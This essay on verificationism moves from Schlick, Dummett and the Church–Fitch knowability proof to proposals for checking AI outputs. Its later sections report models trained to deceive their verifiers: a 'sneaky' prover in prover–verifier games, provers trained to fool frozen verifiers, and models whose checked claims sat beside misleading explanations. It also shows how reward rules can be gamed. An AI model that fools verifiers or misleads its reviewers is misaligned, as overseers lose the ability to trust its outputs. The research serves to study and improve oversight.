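A better objection is that people can understand a statement before anyone knows how to test it. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About twenty-five years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to find it from the dark lines in a star's spectrum. Comte's readers had understood him without knowing this method, so it was not part of what his sentence meant.

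Schlick could reply that they did know one method, since anyone can describe flying to a star, collecting some of it and testing it in a laboratory. But then he has to separate the methods that give a sentence its meaning from those that scientists merely discover. He would presumably count only the methods that follow from the rules for using the words. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes meaning depend entirely on those rules. "The meaning is the method of verification" then adds little to the commonplace that people who know the rules for the words understand the sentence.

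Carnap tried to avoid the dispute in his reply to Ingarden. He said that one can tell whether a sentence is verifiable without knowing what it means, by checking whether the rules of the language connect it deductively with observation sentences. A clerk could do this for the chemists' language *L* by comparing the shapes of symbols. But someone must first translate a sentence of ordinary German or English into symbols, and Pelletier and Linsky point out that this requires already understanding the sentence.

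The argument is weaker against the verification principle, which could be true even if people always had to understand a statement before they could tell whether it was testable. Ingarden therefore used an example aimed at the principle itself. Schlick had called a sentence about an electron containing a nucleus with no effects outside the electron meaningless because nobody could verify it. Ingarden asked how anyone knew that the sentence could not be verified. The only answer is that it describes a nucleus nobody could detect, and a sentence that describes something has a meaning. McGinn, in *A Refutation of Positivism*, presents the point as a dilemma: either a sentence expresses no proposition, which leaves nothing to be verifiable or unverifiable, or it expresses one and is meaningful.

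A positivist can answer the dilemma by saying that understanding the words of a sentence may be enough to show that the whole makes no claim. Wittgenstein's example was "it is five o'clock on the sun". Clock time depends on the sun's position in the sky as seen from a place on Earth, and nobody has said what five o'clock would be on the sun itself. We can notice this without grasping a proposition about the sun. The answer works well for that example but less well for Ingarden's, because people do seem to know what it would be for an electron to contain something undetectable. A positivist who uses testability to expose nonsense must at least explain why "nobody could detect it" is a description in one sentence and nonsense in another.

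### The past and other people's pain

MacDonald found the theory of meaning especially strange for statements about history. Any experience I use to verify a statement must come after I make it, so she asked what future experience of mine could be the whole meaning of "Queen Elizabeth died in 1603" or "the plesiosaurus once lived upon the earth". I might read a parish register or dig up a fossil, but the sentences are about a queen and a reptile, and would mean the same if every register and fossil had been lost.

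Schlick thought it absurd to say that a statement about the past is really about present memories, and he conceded that parts of Carnap's early work could give that impression. He required only that someone could describe a verification without breaking the rules of language, so he could point to what a person at the queen's bedside would have seen. The sentence is then about the past, as it should be. But the description works only for someone who already understands "would have seen in 1603". The past tense has to mean something before anyone can use it to describe a verification, so the argument from understanding applies here too.

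Pain seems to raise the opposite problem. I can see a friend wince now, but it seems that I could never verify his pain as I verify my own, because I can feel only my own. Following ideas of Wittgenstein's, Schlick analyzed the sentence "I can feel only my pain" at length. On one reading, it means that I feel pain only when a certain body is hurt, the one whose back I can see only in a mirror. That is true, but it could have been false, because we can imagine that I felt pain whenever someone injured my friend's body.

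Someone may insist that even then the pain would be mine, only located in my friend's arm. Schlick replied that this person has decided to call every pain he feels "mine". The word "my" then distinguishes nothing, and "I can feel only my pain" becomes a rule for using the word and no longer describes a barrier between people. Schlick concluded that immediate experiences have no owner, and that calling a pain someone's means that it depends on that person's body.

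This removes the supposed impossibility, but it may no longer address what we wanted to know about the friend. Suppose he burns his arm while under an anaesthetic, and I feel the pain in his arm while he feels nothing. On Schlick's account I have found a pain that depends on his body, yet in the ordinary sense he is not in pain. Schlick could add that the friend's own pain would also have to affect what he says and does, but then my feeling something in his arm no longer verifies the statement that he is in pain.

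### Dummett's answer

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett revived the link between meaning and verification in the second half of the twentieth century, on different grounds. He asked what it is to understand a sentence. People learn a language by seeing how others use it, and they show that they have learned it by asserting sentences on good evidence, withdrawing them when the evidence changes, and drawing the right conclusions from them. Speakers can show in this way that they know when people are entitled to say "it is raining", but they could never show that they know what it would be for a sentence to be true when nobody could possibly tell. Dummett concluded that the meaning of a sentence must depend on conditions that speakers can recognize.

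Dummett can use this against the argument from understanding. Its proponents say that a person must understand a sentence before he can look for evidence, and Dummett can ask them what this prior understanding is if the person could never display it to anyone.

Dummett used his view to challenge the assumption that every meaningful statement is either true or false, not to declare sentences meaningless. In "Truth" (1959) he discussed the statement "Jones was brave", made about a man who died without ever facing danger. If nothing anyone could find out would count for or against the statement, Dummett saw no basis for insisting that it must be true or false. Carnap's reduction sentence for "soluble" had left a similar gap for things that never touch water.

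On this approach, a speaker understands "he is in pain" if he knows what behaviour and injuries normally justify saying it, and what would make him take it back, such as signs of pretence. He does not have to feel the pain. Dummett had more trouble with statements about the past. If such a statement can be true only when evidence for it survives, then facts disappear along with their traces, which he found hard to accept. In lectures of 2002 he adopted the more generous view that a statement about the past is true if someone suitably placed at the time could have verified it. This is close to Schlick's answer, and likewise depends on our already understanding what "at the time" means.

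Realists, who think that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever recognize its truth, have a good reply. A speaker understands "Elizabeth coughed at dawn on her tenth birthday" because he knows how to combine words and how to use "coughed", "dawn" and "tenth birthday" in sentences that people can check. He displays this knowledge every day. Dummett could answer that knowing how to combine words does not tell the speaker what it is for the resulting sentence to be true when no possible evidence could show that it is. But it is not clear what more the realist has to supply.

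### The Church–Fitch proof

Dummett's view seems to imply that every truth is knowable. Schlick similarly held that, in principle, every meaningful question can be answered and our knowledge has no limits. From the claim that every truth is knowable, a short proof derives the absurd conclusion that every truth is actually known by somebody at some time. The American logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963 and credited it to an anonymous referee of 1945. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains that the referee was identified in 2005 as Alonzo Church, who had also refuted Ayer's second criterion.

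To illustrate the proof, suppose that a cook served a bowl of rice in 1850 and nobody ever counted the grains. Assuming the number was either even or odd, let *p* be whichever of "the number was even" and "the number was odd" is true. *Kp* means "somebody at some time knows that *p*", ◇ means "it is possible that", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

1. Every truth is knowable: if *p* is true, then ◇*Kp*. (This is the thesis under attack.)
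2. Nobody ever knows that *p*, although it is true: *p* ∧ ¬*Kp*.
3. The whole of line 2 is a truth, so by line 1 it is knowable: ◇*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*).
4. Suppose that somebody did know it: *K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*).
5. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So somebody knows that *p*, and somebody knows that nobody ever knows that *p*: *Kp* ∧ *K*¬*Kp*.
6. People can know only what is true. So from the second half of line 5 it follows that nobody ever knows that *p*. With the first half, this gives *Kp* ∧ ¬*Kp*.
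7. That is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false. We used only logic and the nature of knowledge to refute it, so it could not have been true: ¬◇*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*).
8. Lines 3 and 7 contradict each other. If every truth is knowable, then line 2 must be false, and the same goes for any other statement we might put in place of *p*. So there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
9. Therefore somebody at some time knows each truth: if *p* is true, then *Kp*.

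We can know that either "the number was even and nobody ever knows it" or "the number was odd and nobody ever knows it" is true. But nobody can know which, since anyone who found out that the number was even would make the first sentence false. The question of which sentence is true therefore has an answer that logic prevents us from knowing, which is a clear counterexample to Schlick's claim.

Philosophers largely ignored the proof until the late 1970s, when some of them rediscovered it and took it to refute verificationism. The proof threatens the claim that we could come to know every truth, which is stronger than the verification principle. Versions of it also threaten the claim that we could come to believe every truth rationally. It does not follow that the verification principle is false, because experience can count against "the number was even and nobody ever knows it". A reliable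 record of the count would refute that sentence. A servant's vague recollection might support it, by making an even number slightly more probable without giving anyone knowledge. The sentence therefore passes Carnap's test of confirmability, and it may well be true.

### The intuitionist reply and its price

In 1982 the British philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that the last step of the proof depends on classical logic. Intuitionists do not accept that "not not-*p*" entails "*p*", because they do not think that deriving a contradiction from a statement's denial proves the statement. They accept line 8, so they must say that *p* is never true while nobody knows it. From this they can derive that if *p* is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows it (*p* → ¬¬*Kp*). To reach line 9 they would have to cancel the two negations, and intuitionistic logic has no rule for doing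 so.

Someone who already accepts Dummett's reasons for doubting that every statement is true or false will not see this as a trick. Dummett welcomed *p* → ¬¬*Kp* as the best statement of his position. But the reply has awkward consequences.

The intuitionist cannot say that there is a truth nobody knows, because that contradicts line 8, but he can say that not all truths are known. The two claims are equivalent in classical logic, but in intuitionistic logic the second is weaker, and Williamson proved that asserting it while denying the first is consistent. Still, most people who admit that humanity will never know everything mean that some particular facts will never be known, and the intuitionist has to tell them that they should make only the weaker claim.

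The bowl of rice raises a worse problem, because line 8 also implies that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then *p* is not true. Nobody will ever know that the number of grains was even, so it was not even. But nobody will ever know that it was not even either, so it is not the case that it was not even, which contradicts the first conclusion. The philosopher Philip Percival concluded in 1990 that the intuitionist must deny that any statement remains undecided for ever. The intuitionist can again retreat to the weaker claim that not every statement gets decided.

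The inference from "nobody will ever know it" to "it is not true" has some appeal in mathematics, because for an intuitionist, a proof that nobody could ever prove a statement would refute that statement. It has no appeal for a claim about how many grains of rice were in a bowl when the rice is gone and the cook kept no record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers generally find it unsatisfying to rely on intuitionistic logic alone, though a few defend its consequences as what a theory that ties truth to knowledge should imply.

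Others keep classical logic and weaken the claim that every truth is knowable. Neil Tennant applies the thesis only to statements that somebody could know without contradiction. In 2001 Dummett applied it only to "basic" statements and defined the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts. On his account, "*p* and nobody knows that *p*" can be true because each half is true, even though nobody could know the whole. Critics complain that the only reason for these restrictions is to escape the proof. Tennant replied that the restricted thesis is the one worth arguing about, since people who believe in unknowable truths usually have in mind something more interesting than sentences of this form.

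Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno found that the problem can return despite Tennant's restriction. They assumed that whoever knows something knows that he knows it, and that anything it is possible to know is true. Take a truth *p* that nobody knows. If *p* is knowable, it is possible for somebody to know that *p*, and so possible for somebody to know that *p* is known. By the second assumption, *p* is then known, which contradicts the starting point. Tennant's restriction does not block this argument, because there is no contradiction in knowing that *p* or in knowing that *p* is known. The second assumption looks far too strong, however. On a dry day it is possible for somebody to know that it is raining, since it might have rained, but it is not raining. Tennant and Dummett are committed to something like this assumption because they want truth and knowability to coincide, so the argument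 is a bigger problem for them than for someone who claims only that truths are knowable.

Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that somebody in a different possible situation might know what is true but unknown in ours. If the cook had counted the rice, he could have known that the number was even, and perhaps also that nobody would have known this in a situation where he did not count it. Williamson objected that a person in that other situation cannot single out our situation from all the others in which the cook did not count. Edgington later answered that the person might be able to if the two situations shared enough of their history. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof goes wrong, and if so, where.

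### A rule for people who want to answer to evidence

Part of what the Circle wanted does not depend on any theory of meaning or truth. Mach's remark that science ignores what nobody can confirm or refute was about inquiry rather than meaning. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, held in 1878 that a claim's significance lies in the discernible difference its being true or false makes. Neurath called metaphysical statements "isolated" because they neither follow from statements we accept on evidence or logic nor have consequences for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates this tradition as a conditional rule that if people want evidence to constrain their reasoning, they should avoid statements that experience can neither confirm nor disconfirm, even indirectly.

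Peirce himself went further and made a claim about meaning. He thought it senseless jargon to say that something has all the perceptible properties of wine but is really blood. The conditional rule keeps his advice about inquiry without that claim. A believer may understand what he says about the wine, and it may even be true, but no observation will help him decide whether it is.

The Circle could accept a rule of this form without inconsistency. Its members rejected unconditional commands as beyond proof, but they accepted that "if you want this, do that" is true or false, depending on whether the action serves the goal. Someone who relies on statements that no experience bears on has given up answering to evidence on those points. The rule also leaves room for truths that nobody will ever know. The number of grains in the cook's bowl was even or odd, and an inquirer who follows the rule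 does not rely on a guess about which.

Applying the rule takes judgment, because experience tests statements together and a statement may be connected with observation only through many others. That judgment can go wrong. Mach doubted the existence of atoms for decades, partly because nobody could observe them, although atomic theory already helped to explain how gases behave. In the years after 1905, work by Einstein and the French physicist Jean Perrin on the jostling of tiny particles in liquids persuaded most of the remaining sceptics. The words "however indirectly" should have allowed statements about atoms from the start, but they set no limit on how indirect a connection may be.

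The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the serious worry that, without a precise way to tell when a statement makes a difference, a critic who dismisses it as metaphysics may only be expressing a bias. Neurath and Frank were prepared to argue such cases one at a time. Frank thought that Carnap's purely logical attack would remain ineffective until someone examined what people do with metaphysical statements. A critic who follows their example has to look at how a claim connects with its author's other beliefs, and ask the author what he would expect to be different if it were false. If he answers that nothing would be different, and that he never wanted this belief to depend on evidence, the verification principle gives the critic no further argument.

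## What proposals for checkable AI outputs require

People often ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, and then have to decide whether to believe the answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who gives an algebra problem to a language model. The model answers 42. Bob knows that the model gets 90 per cent of algebra test questions right, but he still does not know whether this answer is right. He could ask for an explanation, but models can produce convincing explanations of wrong answers.

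Developers have the same difficulty when they train a model. They commonly ask people to rate its answers, then adjust it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, the training encourages both. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, proposed training models to support their answers with reasoning that a weaker reader can check. It compared this to asking courts for written opinions that explain their decisions.

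The proposal depends on answers being easier to check than to find, as they often are. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an AI system's output, with or without a supporting argument. The prover is the system that supplies the output. These terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser and other computer scientists founded in the 1980s.

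Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks he cannot tell apart, and his friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds up a sock in each hand, then puts his hands behind his back and decides at random whether to swap the socks. He shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the claim is true, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the socks are identical, the friend can only guess, and has one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row. The man has tested for a difference he cannot see, much as Carnap's blind physicist could determine the colour of a light by touching a dial.

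This test has two useful properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a verifier accepts true claims when they are properly supported. In this test, a friend who sees the difference will always pass. Soundness means that a verifier rarely or never accepts a false claim, whoever presents it. Here, a friend who can't see the difference has at most one chance in 1,024 of passing. Either property is easy to get without the other, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

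Soundness is hard to measure because it has to hold whoever presents the answer. Imagine a verifier that examines 1,000 answers from a model, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. It accepts 720 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so 1.4 per cent of the 730 accepted answers are wrong. The developer then trains the model to get its answers accepted, and the model learns to make a kind of mistake that the verifier accepts 60 per cent of the time. If all 200 wrong answers are now of this kind, the unchanged verifier accepts 120 of them, and 14 per cent of the 840 accepted answers are wrong. The verifier's earlier rate of accepting only 5 per cent of wrong answers did not establish its soundness, because it was measured on ordinary mistakes rather than the ones the verifier is least able to catch.

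### Prover–verifier games

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to produce both properties by training a prover and a verifier against each other. They trained the verifier, a neural network with limited abilities, to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and the prover, a more capable network, to make the verifier answer "yes" whether or not that was correct. The prover's messages can therefore help the verifier only where the verifier can check them.

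The order of play matters. If the prover must commit first to a way of sending messages, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in them, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, its best rule accepts only good proofs, because the prover will then supply good proofs wherever they exist. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier goes first and chooses its rule before seeing the problem, the stable outcomes are exactly those with perfect soundness and completeness.

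They tested the idea on small images that each contained one plus sign, either blue or red. The verifier could look at only part of an image, and the prover, which always argued for blue, sent it coordinates to look at. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further to deceive it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. When they searched directly for the most deceptive coordinates, its score for rejecting false claims fell only to 0.99. Another verifier, which had trained with a prover that always helped it, accepted every false claim. (The paper sometimes labels these scores "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true. A verifier that accepts everything accepts some true claims too, so its precision could not be zero. The paper's other label, "specificity", fits the numbers.)

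Kirchner and colleagues applied the method to language models solving grade-school math word problems, for which they had an answer key. For comparison, they first trained a prover only to get the final answers right. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with this prover's solutions than with those from before the training, especially on problems that it could not reliably solve.

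The researchers then trained a prover and a verifier in repeated rounds:

1. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. They instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded helpful solutions for being correct and getting a high score from the verifier, and sneaky solutions for being incorrect and getting a high score.
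3. They added the prover's new solutions to the training material, and started the next round with a fresh verifier.

In one typical run, the verifier had received about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's initial training. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find mistakes that got past the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. One solution from a late round translates a single phrase of the problem into the wrong equation and gets everything else right. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though nobody had used their judgments to train the model. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

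The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were also hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

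The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems and the other prover about 80 per cent, so the tax was about a quarter of the other prover's correct answers.

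Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without making them less accurate by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answers. They used much weaker models than OpenAI had used, and tested them on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
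|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in an ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative because Kim and Lee did not let that game's prover reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. They also did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. If they can, the tax may come mostly from using one text both to find an answer and to justify it. Mathematicians routinely separate the two, and a published proof is not expected to include the guesses that led to it.

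### Self-proving models and verifiable rewards

In these games the verifier is a trained network, so confidence in its soundness depends on how thorough the attempts to deceive it have been. Amit and colleagues instead use a verifier that a person has written and proved to be sound. A self-proving model produces an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it, and the verifier accepts or rejects.

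Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Suppose the numbers are 462 and 1,071 and the model answers 21. The verifier checks that 21 divides both. The model also supplies 7 and 3, and the verifier checks that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide this difference, so no common divisor is larger than 21. No prover can pass both checks with a wrong answer.

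Other verifiers make random choices and have a small chance of error. Let *s* be the highest probability with which the verifier accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question and whatever the prover does. Let β be the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn at random from the kind the model was trained on. The model then answers such a question correctly with a probability of at least β − *s*. For example, if β is 95 per cent and *s* is 1 per cent, at least 94 per cent of the answers are correct. This is an average over questions, but running the verifier on his own question also gives Bob a guarantee for that question. If 42 is wrong, the verifier will accept it with a probability of at most 1 per cent.

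Verifiers of this kind exist in principle for a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. But somebody must first define exactly what counts as a correct answer, which computer scientists can do for common divisors but nobody has done for whether an essay is good.

One method that Amit and colleagues propose for training such models is to let the model try to convince the verifier, then adjust the model towards its successful attempts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues named in 2024, as an implementation of this idea. In this training, the developer gives a model many tasks, uses a program to check each result, and adjusts the model towards results that pass. Ananthula and Kumarappan note in *Decodable but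 Not Faithful* (2026) that developers increasingly train reasoning models with verifiable rewards from mathematics, computer code and other structured tasks.

Training a model on verifiable rewards doesn't necessarily give the user anything to check. A program that grades mathematics in training often just compares the model's final answer with an answer key, which Bob doesn't have when he asks the model a question. The OpenAI prover whose solutions became unintelligible was trained on rewards of this kind, and people found its solutions harder to check as it became more accurate. A self-proving model, by contrast, gives its user a proof of the particular answer.

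### Certificates, filters and reviewers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, applies proof to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate. The certificate is a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification if the model is right. For a program that controls the gates of a dam, the model would describe how the water level depends on rainfall and the position of the gates, and the specification might set a maximum level. The certificate would cover only the rainfall that the model allows for.

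Some businesses already check a chatbot's replies against formal rules. Amazon, for example, offers a tool called Automated Reasoning checks. A company turns a policy, such as its rules on parental leave, into statements of logic. Software then translates each reply into the same notation and tests whether it agrees with those statements. If the policy requires twelve months' service and the chatbot tells an employee that six are enough, the software can detect the contradiction, and the company can block the reply, correct it or add a warning. Because the software compares replies with the formal version of the policy, a mistake in that version will produce mistaken verdicts.

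A verifier can also be a second language model. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, defended an answer with three to five smaller claims. Another, the verifier, challenged the weakest of these and then accepted or rejected the defence. An answer counted as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it. On graduate-level science questions, one pair of models produced answers that met this standard for 77 per cent of the questions, and 84.2 per cent of those answers were correct. A stricter pair did so for only 43 per cent, but 97.6 per cent of those answers were correct. On a harder set of questions, for some weaker pairs, accepted answers were correct no more often than rejected ones, or even less often. Sedoc and colleagues therefore do not claim that the method guarantees soundness.

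Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* what a human reviewer would need to have such a guarantee. In their example, an organizer wants to check a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet *J* requirements about rooms and speakers, and the organizer checks one at random against the records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model replies.

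That can be a very weak check. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, each random check misses the conflict 99 per cent of the time. The organizer would need 299 independent checks to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5 per cent, but checking every requirement once would take only 100. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them, as with the socks, where each round exposes a false claim half the time.

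More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If each round has a 98 per cent chance that the model answers adequately and the reviewer checks correctly, a true claim has a 90 per cent chance of surviving five rounds but only a 67 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting a review into small checks can keep both kinds of error within set limits when a single large check cannot. Their proof takes the reliability of human reviewers as given, and their simulations used only language models, so it is still unclear how often real reviewers would meet the proof's conditions.

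### What a system may say, what earns reward and what people may rely on

These proposals impose three kinds of rule. Suppose a manager asks an AI system why sales fell in March, and the system replies that orders from one region dropped by 12 per cent and that customers have grown tired of the brand. A program can check the first claim against the company's records but cannot check the second.

- A rule of assertion stops the system from giving the manager the explanation about tired customers.
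- A rule of reward lets the system give that explanation, but never rewards it for doing so in training.
- A rule of reliance lets the manager read both explanations, but allows her to act only on the one about orders.

| Proposal | What the verifier checks | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier games | Solutions to problems with known answers | Reward |
| Verifiable rewards | Final answers, or whether code passes tests | Reward |
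| Self-proving models | A proof of each answer | Reward in training, reliance in use |
| Proof certificates | Whether a system meets a specification, given a model of the world | Reliance |
| Formal-rule filters | Whether a reply agrees with a written policy | Assertion, if the company blocks replies that fail |
| Deliberation between models (Sedoc and colleagues) | Smaller claims that support an answer | Assertion, if the system withholds the other answers |
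| Human review (Zhang and colleagues) | Details that bear on a fixed claim | Reliance |

A checkable-only rule lets an AI system assert, or be rewarded for, only claims that its verifier can check. Rules of reliance are milder because they let the system make claims that nobody can check. For example, a self-proving model may fail to prove a correct answer, but its user can still read the answer and look for other evidence.

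Rules about what to reward and rules about what a model may assert are less separate in practice than in the example, because training changes what a model says. If training rewards only checkable explanations, the model may gradually stop offering other kinds, even if no rule forbids them.

### Unchecked and meaningless

None of these proposals depends on the view that an uncheckable statement is meaningless. A verifier is incomplete if it rejects true claims that are properly supported, so anyone who uses this definition accepts that a claim can be true even if the verifier rejects it. Zhang and colleagues say that statements without a definite truth value are "outside the model", which limits the scope of their theorems but leaves open what such statements mean. Kirchner and colleagues mention that people easily recognize a face but struggle to explain how they know whose it is. Their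 method cannot help with such claims, but they do not doubt that the claims can be right.

A rule that accepts only what a verifier can check would be far less plausible as a theory of meaning than anything the Vienna Circle defended. Schlick required only that someone could describe a verification without contradiction. A verifier, by contrast, is a particular program or person with limited time, and what it can check changes whenever somebody improves it. When a developer writes a test for whether a program sorts names correctly, the claim that it does becomes checkable, but the claim's meaning doesn't change.

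The results of Sedoc and colleagues also show that unaccepted answers can be useful. Their stricter pair of models left 57 per cent of the questions without a reliable answer, yet about 63 per cent of the answers to those questions were correct. A user who needs near-certainty has good reason to set those answers aside, but they were plainly not nonsense.

Refuting the verification principle therefore does not refute a rule that rewards a model only for checkable statements. A developer can agree that untestable statements are meaningful, and that some are true, but still decline to reward a model for making them. The rule resembles the conditional advice that survived the principle, which is that people who want evidence to constrain their reasoning should avoid statements that experience cannot bear on. The rule needs a practical defence, such as that it makes answers more reliable and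 its drawbacks are acceptable. Experiments can test that defence, and the legibility tax is one of the drawbacks they have measured.

The difference becomes smaller once a developer turns the rule into a score. Suppose a model gets one point for each claim that the verifier confirms and nothing for anything else. A true statement that the verifier cannot check then gets no points, just like a false statement or a string of random words. The score therefore doesn't distinguish uncheckable statements from meaningless ones, even if the developer does.

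The Vienna Circle distinguished false statements from meaningless ones, but a score that awards a point only for each verified claim gives zero to both false and uncheckable claims. A developer could restore the distinction by deducting a point for each claim that the verifier refutes, but this would reward the model for replacing a checkable claim with an uncheckable one whenever the checkable claim is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a checkable claim with a 40 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while an uncheckable claim would still earn zero.

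Some existing methods give no credit to answers or claims that haven't been verified, even if they are correct. When Amit and colleagues train a model on the verifier's verdicts, they adjust it only after an accepted proof, so a correct answer with a failed proof has no more effect on training than a wrong answer. Sedoc and colleagues accept an answer only if every supporting claim is "specific, verifiable, and mutually consistent", so one uncheckable claim should be enough to keep a correct answer from being accepted. In the review that Zhang and colleagues describe, questions that only ask for clarification may guide the reviewer but never count as evidence, and a claim fails by default if the reviewer runs out of rounds.

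A filter that checks replies against formal rules also needs a policy for sentences it cannot translate into logic. If it blocks them, the chatbot can discuss only what existing rules cover. If it lets them through, a customer may think the filter approved the whole reply when it checked only part of it.

Ananthula and Kumarappan found an extreme case of unchecked text that looked checked. They trained small language models to write an explanation of a piece of code, followed by a short claim about the code that a program could check. They also trained the models so that the program's verdict could be read from their internal states while they processed the explanation, and this worked 98.6 per cent of the time. The claims were correct, but the fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. A reader who saw that a claim had passed the check could easily have trusted the explanation next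 to it.

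## Which objections carry over to a verifier of AI outputs

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an AI system to rewrite the function that sorts customers' orders by date. The system makes the change and reports in five sentences: "The tests pass. The function sorts every input. No user data will ever leak. A full disk on the orders server caused last week's outage. Release should wait." The programmer has a verifier that can run programs, check proofs and search the company's logs. Under a checkable-only rule, the system could assert, or earn reward for, only what this verifier can check.

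| Claim | What the verifier could do | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Run them | Whether they are good tests |
| The function sorts every input | Try many inputs, or check a proof | Untried inputs, or differences between the proof's model and the real program |
| No user data will ever leak | Look for leaks, or check a proof about certain routes | Other routes, and later versions of the software |
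| A full disk caused the outage | Compare the logs with what a full disk would produce | Other possible causes |
| Release should wait | Check the facts behind the advice | Whether avoiding the risk is worth the delay |

The programmer understands all five sentences and isn't defending a theory of meaning. But several objections to the verification principle concern what a test can establish, and those may apply to her verifier too. Few writers have connected the two subjects. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) discusses the positivists' failure to reduce meaning to observation and deduction, but he asks whether language models understand words, not how people should check what the models write. Much of the comparison is therefore an untested argument, though experiments bear on parts of it.

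Two objections don't carry over to a checkable-only rule, because the rule doesn't rely on the claims they dispute. The Church–Fitch proof is an objection to the claim that every truth is knowable. Berlin's argument that people must understand a sentence before verifying it is an objection to the view that meaning is the method of verification. His argument does have a practical counterpart, because somebody has to understand "sorts every input" well enough to write it in a form that a program can check.

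### Universal claims and their denials

Finite tests can't establish that the function sorts every input, just as finite samples can't establish that all copper conducts. There are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, or about 10⁹⁶, which is too many to try. But a programmer has an option that a chemist lacks, because she can read the function's instructions and reason about them. Agarwal (2026) points out in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that people accept a sorting procedure because they can prove it works on every admissible input, not because it has sorted many lists.

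Suppose the function inserts orders one at a time into a list that starts empty. An empty list is sorted by date. If the list is sorted, and the function inserts the next order after all those with the same or an earlier date and before all those with a later date, the list stays sorted. So the final list is sorted, however many orders there were.

This proof applies to the function as the proof describes it. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that a search routine he had written for Java's standard library failed on very long lists, and that a textbook routine with a published proof of correctness had the same fault. Both routines found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a long enough list, the sum was too large for the computer to store as an ordinary whole number, and the proof did not account for that limit.

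The proof must also establish the right property. Agarwal describes the goal of sorting as producing a sorted list, but a function that always returns an empty list would achieve that too. The programmer needs a proof that the result is sorted and contains exactly the orders she supplied.

"No user data will ever leak" is harder to verify. Computer scientists can prove that some programs never send private data to a particular output. But such a proof doesn't cover data lost through a stolen laptop, and "ever" includes versions of the software that nobody has written yet. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned with their intended objectives can be reliable, cover every system and input, and finish in a reasonable time, although a procedure can have any two of these properties. The argument relies partly on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no single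 method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, such as a particular sorting function.

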